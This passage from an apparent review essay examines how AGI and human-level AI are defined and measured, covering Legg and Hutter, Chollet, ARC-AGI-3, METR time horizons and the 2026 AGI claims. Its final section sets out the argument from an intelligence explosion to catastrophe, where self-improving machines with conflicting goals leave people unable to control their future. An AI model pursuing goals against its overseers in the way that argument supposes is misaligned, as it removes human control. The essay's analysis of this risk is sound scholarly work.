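In Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a million times less, so very simple environments dominate the total and an agent gets almost no credit for a skill like practising medicine. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. They point out that much of the brain exists to process information from our senses and is therefore "quite specialised", and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us. Shane Legg,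 who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had therefore made LeCun's point about the brain eighteen years earlier, and Hassabis's point too, since he was describing universal intelligence.

Another problem with the formula is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which chess is a single short command. If chess had a weight of 1/2 and the left-hand button 1/8, the chess program would score 0.5 and the simple learner only 0.21. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for very capable agents, provided the language is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one.

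No program can calculate K exactly either, so nobody can compute an agent's true score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the formula into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the formula's starting point, Occam's razor.

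### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a mathematical form of the idea that nothing can be good at everything. Under his "no free lunch" theorems, all methods of learning do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose a machine has seen three ones in a row and has to predict the next binary digit, and every four-digit sequence is equally likely. Then 1111 is as likely as 1110, so predicting a one will work no better than predicting a zero. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes a related consequence for choosing between methods. Engineers usually test several methods on data they have held back and keep the best one, but they would do just as well keeping the worst one unless they can assume something about which problems they will face.

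The theorems therefore rule out a learner that beats guesswork on average across all conceivable problems, but not one that does well on every problem we actually have, because those problems aren't a random selection. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that the basic result holds for a group of equally likely problems only if shuffling the answers to any problem in the group produces another problem in the group. Real problems are very unlikely to meet this condition. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of Scotland would produce a landscape unlike any on Earth.

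Wolpert reasonably replies that critics still have to justify whatever they assume about the world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that he must also justify his own assumption that all problems are equally likely. At least some evidence supports the critics' assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) shows that real data, unlike nearly all the data in Wolpert's average, are highly compressible, which means they are full of patterns. It also shows that neural networks are biased toward simple patterns, and that the biases of networks designed for images suit even tables of figures. A single learner can therefore be useful in very different fields.

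Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that true generality is impossible. They add that a system with finite energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, would have almost none for each. This would follow if tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns algebra has also learned part of physics, accounting and engineering, and doesn't have to learn that part again for each subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but stress that it can also hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Which effect is larger has to be determined by experiment, not from the theorems.

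### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then at Google, agreed with LeCun about human beings but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations are from anything it had met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilful counts as more intelligent.

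Chollet separates intelligence from skill because developers can give a program skill by building in what they know about a task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

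We take a strong human chess player to be intelligent because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program. Chollet holds that the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, and that the program was no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to call someone generally fit. Human bodies can also do many things they didn't evolve for, such as climbing Everest. But the fittest person alive would die at once on Venus, and our bodies are useless in nearly all of the universe.

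Chollet thinks our minds are limited in the same way, and he gives examples. When people see a few dots on a page, they are very good at finding a short route through all of them. When they are asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest remaining dot. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

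These examples support LeCun's claim that we are specialised but weaken his claim that we can't see it. We can describe a four-dimensional puzzle precisely, write a program to solve it and notice that we couldn't have solved it in our heads. There may be other weaknesses that we can't detect, but nobody can give an example of one without having detected it.

Although Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", he thinks researchers should measure AI against it. He argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the tasks that matter to people are the only range we currently know how to assess. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He designed a set of puzzles, ARC, to compare how well people and machines handle unfamiliar problems.

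Chollet says that he isn't offering the one true definition of intelligence, which is wise, because a more efficient learner isn't always more intelligent. Suppose one student learns calculus in a month and never gets any further, while another takes a year and goes on to prove new theorems. Most people would call the second more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) similarly doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

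### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the word "general". They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's Charter, for example, defines AGI as a system that already does most economically valuable work.

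This is a useful way to sort definitions, though some don't fit neatly. Goldfeder and colleagues treat Legg and Hutter's formula as a measure of what an agent can do rather than what it can learn. But the agent isn't told the rules of its environment and has to discover what earns a reward, so a slow learner gets a low score. Goldfeder and colleagues also write that Legg and Hutter found human intelligence "far too limited". Legg and Hutter actually used those words about the habit of calling a machine intelligent only when it resembles a person.

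They then apply three tests. A definition must be feasible, meaning something could in principle satisfy it. It must be internally consistent, so a definition of general intelligence has to describe something general. And it must be assessable, so researchers can measure progress. Legg and Hutter's definition fails the first test, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. Hassabis's and Chollet's fail the second, because they refer to human abilities. OpenAI's fails the third, because a tester would need an endless list of jobs.

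No definition of general intelligence can pass both of the first two tests, because one that covers every task counts as infeasible and one that covers fewer counts as inconsistent. The definitions fail because Goldfeder and colleagues have decided that "general" must mean "universal", a reading Hassabis rejected, and not because each has its own flaw. In ordinary English, "general" doesn't mean "universal". A hospital can be called general even though it doesn't treat animals.

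Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks.

SAI avoids the inconsistency by not using the word "general", but it has trouble with the other two tests. No system could exceed humans at noughts and crosses, though this is easy to fix by requiring the system to do at least as well as people. Assessment is harder, because a tester checking that a system can learn to beat humans at any task would need the same endless list of jobs that made OpenAI's definition unworkable. Measuring speed of learning doesn't avoid this, because the tester still has to decide which tasks to time. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say what makes a task useful, or whether speed means hours, examples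 or computing power, and these measures could rank the same two systems differently.

SAI is also a strange goal for people who want AI to specialise, because a system that could learn to outdo us at everything would satisfy most existing definitions of AGI and come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues mean that one system shouldn't try to do everything at once. They argue that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably do worse at each task than a specialist.

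AlphaFold is good evidence for this, but there is now good evidence against it. Harrison Dupré reported in November 2026 that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which other people use to write software and letters. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often send different questions to different parts of their network, which they already count as a form of specialisation. On that view, a single system with many specialised parts is a specialist, though most people would call it a generalist.

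### Whether Magnus Carlsen is any good at chess

Goldfeder and colleagues also use chess as their main example. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best player in history, so he shows how far a human can adapt to the game. Yet programs play far better than he does, and are no longer hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it.

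This is a fair point about how well people play, but it has little bearing on how general they are. A decathlete will usually lose the 100 metres to a specialist sprinter but is still an all-rounder. Generality is how many different things an agent can do or learn, so an agent could be fairly bad at all of them and still be very general. To show that people are narrow, LeCun needs tasks that people can't learn at all, and Chollet's four-dimensional puzzles are much better examples than chess.

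Hassabis's reply, that people invented chess, is more relevant because inventing a game is a different ability from playing it. But people invent games that suit them. Chess has a flat board, few enough pieces to keep track of, and rules that a child can learn in an afternoon, so it is one of the tasks we are unusually good at. Many people also developed the game over centuries by adjusting its rules, so its invention is better evidence about human societies than about the brain. The same is true of the invention of the 747 and of the programs that beat Carlsen.

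Changing the rules would be a better test. Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that Kasparov would still be a formidable player under new rules, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it. That contrast has since weakened, because programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero can learn a new game from its rules alone. But AlphaZero learns by playing millions of games against itself, whereas Kasparov could play quite well after a short explanation. Chollet's definition measures this difference between people and such programs.

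### What remains once the range is fixed

Most of the dispute between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general." Both men would agree that people can learn a fixed range of tasks, such as all the mental work that people currently do for pay. They would also agree that people can't learn most computable tasks, and that the AI of December 2025 fell short of people in important ways. The standard for calling intelligence general also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder.

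Even when the range is fixed, it is unclear whose abilities count. People as a group can do every job, but each person can do only a few, and a surgeon would need years of retraining to become a patent lawyer. A machine that could do all these jobs would have a much wider range than any person. Someone who says that AI will be "as general as a human" may mean one person's range or everybody's, and the second is far harder to match.

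Two factual disagreements remain. One is whether a single system trained on everything will outperform a collection of specialists. Developers are spending heavily to test this, and broad models have done much better than one would expect from the argument from finite energy. The other is how many valuable tasks lie outside the human range. If there are many, as Goldfeder and colleagues believe, then a laboratory that aims only to match people will miss much of what AI could do.

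Neither disagreement makes much difference to how powerful a machine would be if it could learn every job people do. Its owner could run an economy or an army with it, even if it was very bad at four-dimensional puzzles. LeCun is not very worried about such machines because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, but that claim doesn't depend on how general human intelligence is.

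## Human level as a measuring stick

People who agree on which tasks count can still disagree about whether a machine does them as well as a person. The answer depends on which people the machine is compared with, what help each side may have, and how the results are combined into a verdict. In 2026, different choices led researchers to opposite conclusions about much the same models.

### One score from ten abilities

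*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to express human level as a single number. It defines AGI as AI that thinks at least as flexibly and as well as "a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Erik Brynjolfsson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models.

"A Definition of AGI" takes most of its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

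| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

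Both models scored zero on memory storage tasks that most people find easy, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or applying a format a colleague explained earlier in the week. Neither model kept anything from one conversation to the next.

These scores are out of date, since developers have released several generations of models after GPT-5, but the pattern is still instructive. On the first four abilities in the table, which a system can largely learn from text, GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent. On the other six it scored 21 out of 60, or 35 per cent. Researchers call a profile like this "jagged". A publisher who wanted reports summarised might have thought GPT-5 nearly human, but a film editor would have found it useless.

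A total score can hide uneven abilities. Suppose one system gets nine out of ten on each of ten abilities, and another gets full marks on nine but zero on memory storage. Both total 90 per cent. The first could probably hold down most office jobs. The second would forget on Tuesday what a client had asked for on Monday, so it might fail at whole jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

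Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would separate the two systems, because a zero on any ability would make the total zero. But it would also give zero to a deaf person, since hearing is one of the ten abilities. Even when the scores are added, a deaf person can't get more than 88 per cent, because they lose 10 per cent for hearing and another 2 per cent for remembering sounds. Yet a deaf accountant doesn't lack general intelligence. People and machines both find other ways to do things when they lack an ability.

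Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of these other ways when machines use them. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by letting a model reread huge amounts of text each time, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and it fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. That is a good reason to expect trouble with long projects, but a poor one to mark down a system that does a two-hour job perfectly well with its notes in front of it. The score measures cognition, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that it doesn't directly predict which jobs a machine could take over.

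### Profiles by percentile

Burnell and colleagues complained in March 2026 that existing measures of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues set their standard by judging what a well-educated adult should be able to do. Many well-educated adults would fall short of a perfect score, because it requires mastery of everything on the list.

Google DeepMind's framework also has ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Mathematics and speed, which together make up a fifth of the other score, are not among the ten.

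The procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning private, so that the system can't have met the answers in training, and an independent party should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school.
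3. For each faculty, report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. Most people would fall below the median on something too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true proportion is higher, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but it must still be well under half. A system could therefore fall below the median on one faculty and still be better rounded than most of the people in the sample.

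The percentile profile also can't show how far a machine has passed human level, only that it has. A system that barely beats everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is a thousand times better.

The paper's profiles are all of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them. They also had no general rule for handling tools. They want to test a whole system, including its tools, because that is what users get. But a history quiz no longer tests a system's memory if the system can look up the answers. At a minimum, they require that people taking the tests get the same tools.

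### Which humans?

DeepMind's sample suits a claim about general intelligence, but anyone who wants to know whether a machine could do a particular job has to compare it with the people who do that job. The median adult can't translate Finnish into Korean, so a program that does it badly still beats nearly everyone. The median adult can't land an airliner either, and no airline would use an autopilot just because it matched the median adult.

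A machine's lead over ordinary people can shrink or reverse when the machine is compared with experts instead. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over ordinary people was twice its lead over coached champion debaters. Expert performance in every field at once is a much higher standard, one that no human meets.

A team of experts with tools is even harder to beat. If the tools include the AI, the team can always submit the AI's answer unchanged, so the AI can win only when the people make its work worse. This comparison measures whether people still have anything to add, which may be more useful for an employer to know, but it no longer measures whether the AI has reached human level.

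### Learning unfamiliar games

Another measure, ARC-AGI-3, is based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. It is a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human standard comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers had not selected for skill at puzzles. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This leaves out anyone who gave up, so the standard is probably a bit better than the median person's performance.

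Progress was very fast:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the November figures come from two posts by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

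In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much this helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores come from different setups. TNW made the same mistake before pointing it out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

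TNW also reports that Astra did better in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort turned off (96.7 per cent) than in the standard setup at maximum effort. Astra evidently could work out nearly all the games, and lost marks in the standard setup mostly because it did not retain what it had worked out. This is the memory problem that Hendrycks and colleagues described, and the adapted setup is a contortion that compensates for it very successfully.

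The standard setup is better for ranking models against each other because it treats every company's models alike. The adapted setup is better for comparing models with people because it is closer to the conditions under which the public played. People don't have to write themselves a note before each move to remember their plan. ARC Prize publishes both results but thinks a future AGI should manage without the adaptations.

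In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they won, and it acknowledges that Astra matched and surpassed people on this measure. But the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts at that rate.

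ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most things people do at work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

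METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour task. So the horizon at 80 per cent reliability would be a quarter of the two-hour headline figure.

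A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model will succeed half the time at every two-hour job. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

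Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026, and estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR needed new, harder tasks to measure this because it considered results above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had already given an example of this unreliability from early 2026, when one model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours but could plausibly have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66.

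The speed of improvement is better established than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But an error as large as the differences between people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put the latest figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because the tasks were harder than the successful attempts suggested.

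This has a fairly small effect on forecasts, because at a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to a little over four months.

The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take a person 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks which take 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty is much steadier, which is reassuring for measurements of recent progress.

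### From clean tasks to real jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Results are worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they were improving, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

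The choice of people matters here too, because a model can outperform a good contractor who is new to a project and still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff. METR says its human testers are like new hires or freelance contractors, because they start each task with no knowledge of its background. An employee who has worked on a project for a year would often be much faster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) used a standard closer to that employee's. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its staff.

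The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the most capable models of 1 September, the horizon he extrapolates is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate. This implies that OpenAI's staff could rely on AI for tasks of only about 12 minutes.

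Naam is right that clean tasks make the models look more capable than they are, and METR has long said so itself. His ratios are less reliable, because he compared OpenAI's figures with horizons he inferred from Epoch's index rather than horizons METR had measured. Staff may also bring their AI tools problems that nobody could solve, which would shorten the internal horizon without showing that the models are worse than people. A fair comparison would measure how often a colleague succeeds at the same requests.

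### The argument in Nature

In February 2026, Nature published an essay by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four professors at the University of California San Diego, who argued that AGI already existed. Johnson, who summarised the essay for the university, quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too" (LLMs are large language models). They reasoned as follows:

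1. General intelligence means breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking or superiority to people. No individual person is perfect or has mastered everything.
3. We should judge machines as we judge each other, by increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve.
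4. The best language models had reached the lower two tiers, so we should grant them general intelligence.

The evidence for the lowest tier is strong. In a 2025 Turing test at the same university, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues are also right that critics often demand more of machines than of people. But as Chollet argued about chess, a skill that is good evidence of general ability in a person is much weaker evidence in a program. The same is true of an olympiad medal. A month after the essay appeared, models at the expert tier scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public could solve. Astra closed that gap by September, but a high score on one kind of test is still weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

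Chen and colleagues answer the claim that intelligence needs a body by pointing out that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. This is a good answer about bodies, but a better comparison for memory is Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. He did well on intelligence tests and could hold a conversation, which supports Chen's side, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Both sides could accept that a system with no lasting memory is intelligent but can't do most jobs unaided.

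In reply to the essay, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus argued that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. An older, related complaint is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. But AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. If these systems work by statistical approximation, then statistical approximation can handle many new problems.

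The objection can also mean that models don't understand anything, however well they perform. No test score could refute that, but the claim is about whether models are human-like, and Chen and colleagues had said that they needn't be. A third reading is that models become unreliable when a task is open-ended and nobody can check the answer automatically. This version has held up best, because it fits METR's results on judgement and Epoch's on real work, though METR's results also show the weakness shrinking.

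In response to the complaint that models make things up, Chen and colleagues note that people have false memories and biases too. That shows error is compatible with intelligence, but an employer would still want to know how often the errors happen and whether anyone can spot them. A model that makes errors in fluent, confident prose may be harder to supervise than a person who hesitates.

### The claims of September 2026

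After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived." Both companies gain when customers and investors believe this, and AGI has also been a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which runs an annual conference on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, and said that none is generally accepted. The tests include Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test, ARC-AGI and METR's time horizons.

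For some of these tests, including the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society had no direct results for Astra and could cite only earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot account for. Language models may pass it too easily, since their designers can't fully account for anything they produce. By contrast, a model without a robot body would fail the coffee test however intelligent it was.

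Astra's scores on current benchmarks were also uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These are percentages of a perfect score, so nobody can tell which are above human level without knowing what a competent person would get.

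Within days of the two statements, OpenAI also published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that what several systems can do together is not evidence of what one of them can do. This is a fair criticism of a claim about Astra, but it would matter much less to somebody worried about OpenAI's power, since the company can use both systems.

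Marcus answered Huang with a test he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they had said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder to change the standard later, though a system could still pass while being poor at much else.

If Brockman and Huang meant what Chen and colleagues meant, their claim is reasonable, though Chen and colleagues had made it seven months earlier. OpenAI's Charter sets a much higher standard, because its definition is based on performance at work. That is the definition that matters to anyone whose job is at stake, though Chen and colleagues would say it confuses intelligence with profitability. Hong's test is evidence against the claim under the Charter's definition, because GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one Brockman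 was describing, did not meet the standard for staff at a single research organisation. Epoch's work may be harder than most, but the Charter's definition covers most of the economy, and Astra's results cover far less than that.

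## The argument from human-level AI to catastrophe

People who fear a catastrophe care whether AI has reached human level mainly because of what they expect to happen next. Their best-known argument goes like this:

1. AI will reach human level. This premise consists of nothing but the comparison with people.
2. Human-level AI can do AI research, so AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Here the comparison sets the starting point and measures how far the machines go.
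3. Far greater intelligence brings far greater power, as it did for humans over gorillas. Here a comparison between species is the evidence.
4. The goals of such machines may conflict with ours. This premise doesn't use the comparison.
5. Therefore, people could lose control of their future. The conclusion uses the comparison only because the premises do.

The idea of self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind.

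Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that outperforms every human at every intellectual task, which is a much higher starting point than human level. Later writers lowered the starting point, because a machine only has to match AI researchers to replace them. Good also thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but engineers have made a lot of progress without much of either kind of understanding.

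Good was hopeful. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and mentioned only as a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, by 1998 Good suspected that the word "survival" should have been "extinction".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, when the best public model was GPT-4. Vinge compared the change to the arrival of human beings. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can adapt faster by trying out ideas in their heads, and he expected machines to outpace us in a similar way.

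Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that an intelligence explosion might give the first machine far beyond human level a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that such a machine could have almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. This is much stronger than the conclusion of the argument above, which is only that AI could cause a catastrophe, because its goals may conflict with ours. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that a conflict is close to certain.

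### How fast AI could improve itself

Machines could keep designing better machines forever without an intelligence explosion, though Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. For example, a machine might design another that is 1 per cent better, which designs another that is 0.5 per cent better, with each later improvement half the size of the one before. Every machine would be better than its designer, but the total improvement would never get much past 2 per cent.

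An explosion therefore depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treats this as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence, much as an economist might ask about the returns on reinvesting profits. A simple equation shows what is at stake:

dA/dt = A^r

Here A is how capable AI is, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and r is how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r were zero, better AI wouldn't speed up research at all. Let A start at 1, and let a "year" be the time it would take to double A if research stayed at its starting speed. Three values of r give very different futures:

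- If r = 0.5, then A = (1 + t/2)².
- If r = 1, then A = eᵗ.
- If r = 2, then A = 1/(1 − t).

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for A to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.125 years | 0.999 years |

When r is 0.5, AI improves by more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then, but we can't work out from it when that happens.

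Bostrom's model resembles the last case. He assumed that human effort alone would double a machine's intelligence every eighteen months, then added the machine's own work, which increases with its intelligence. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

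### The case for diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He considers the claim that they would extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

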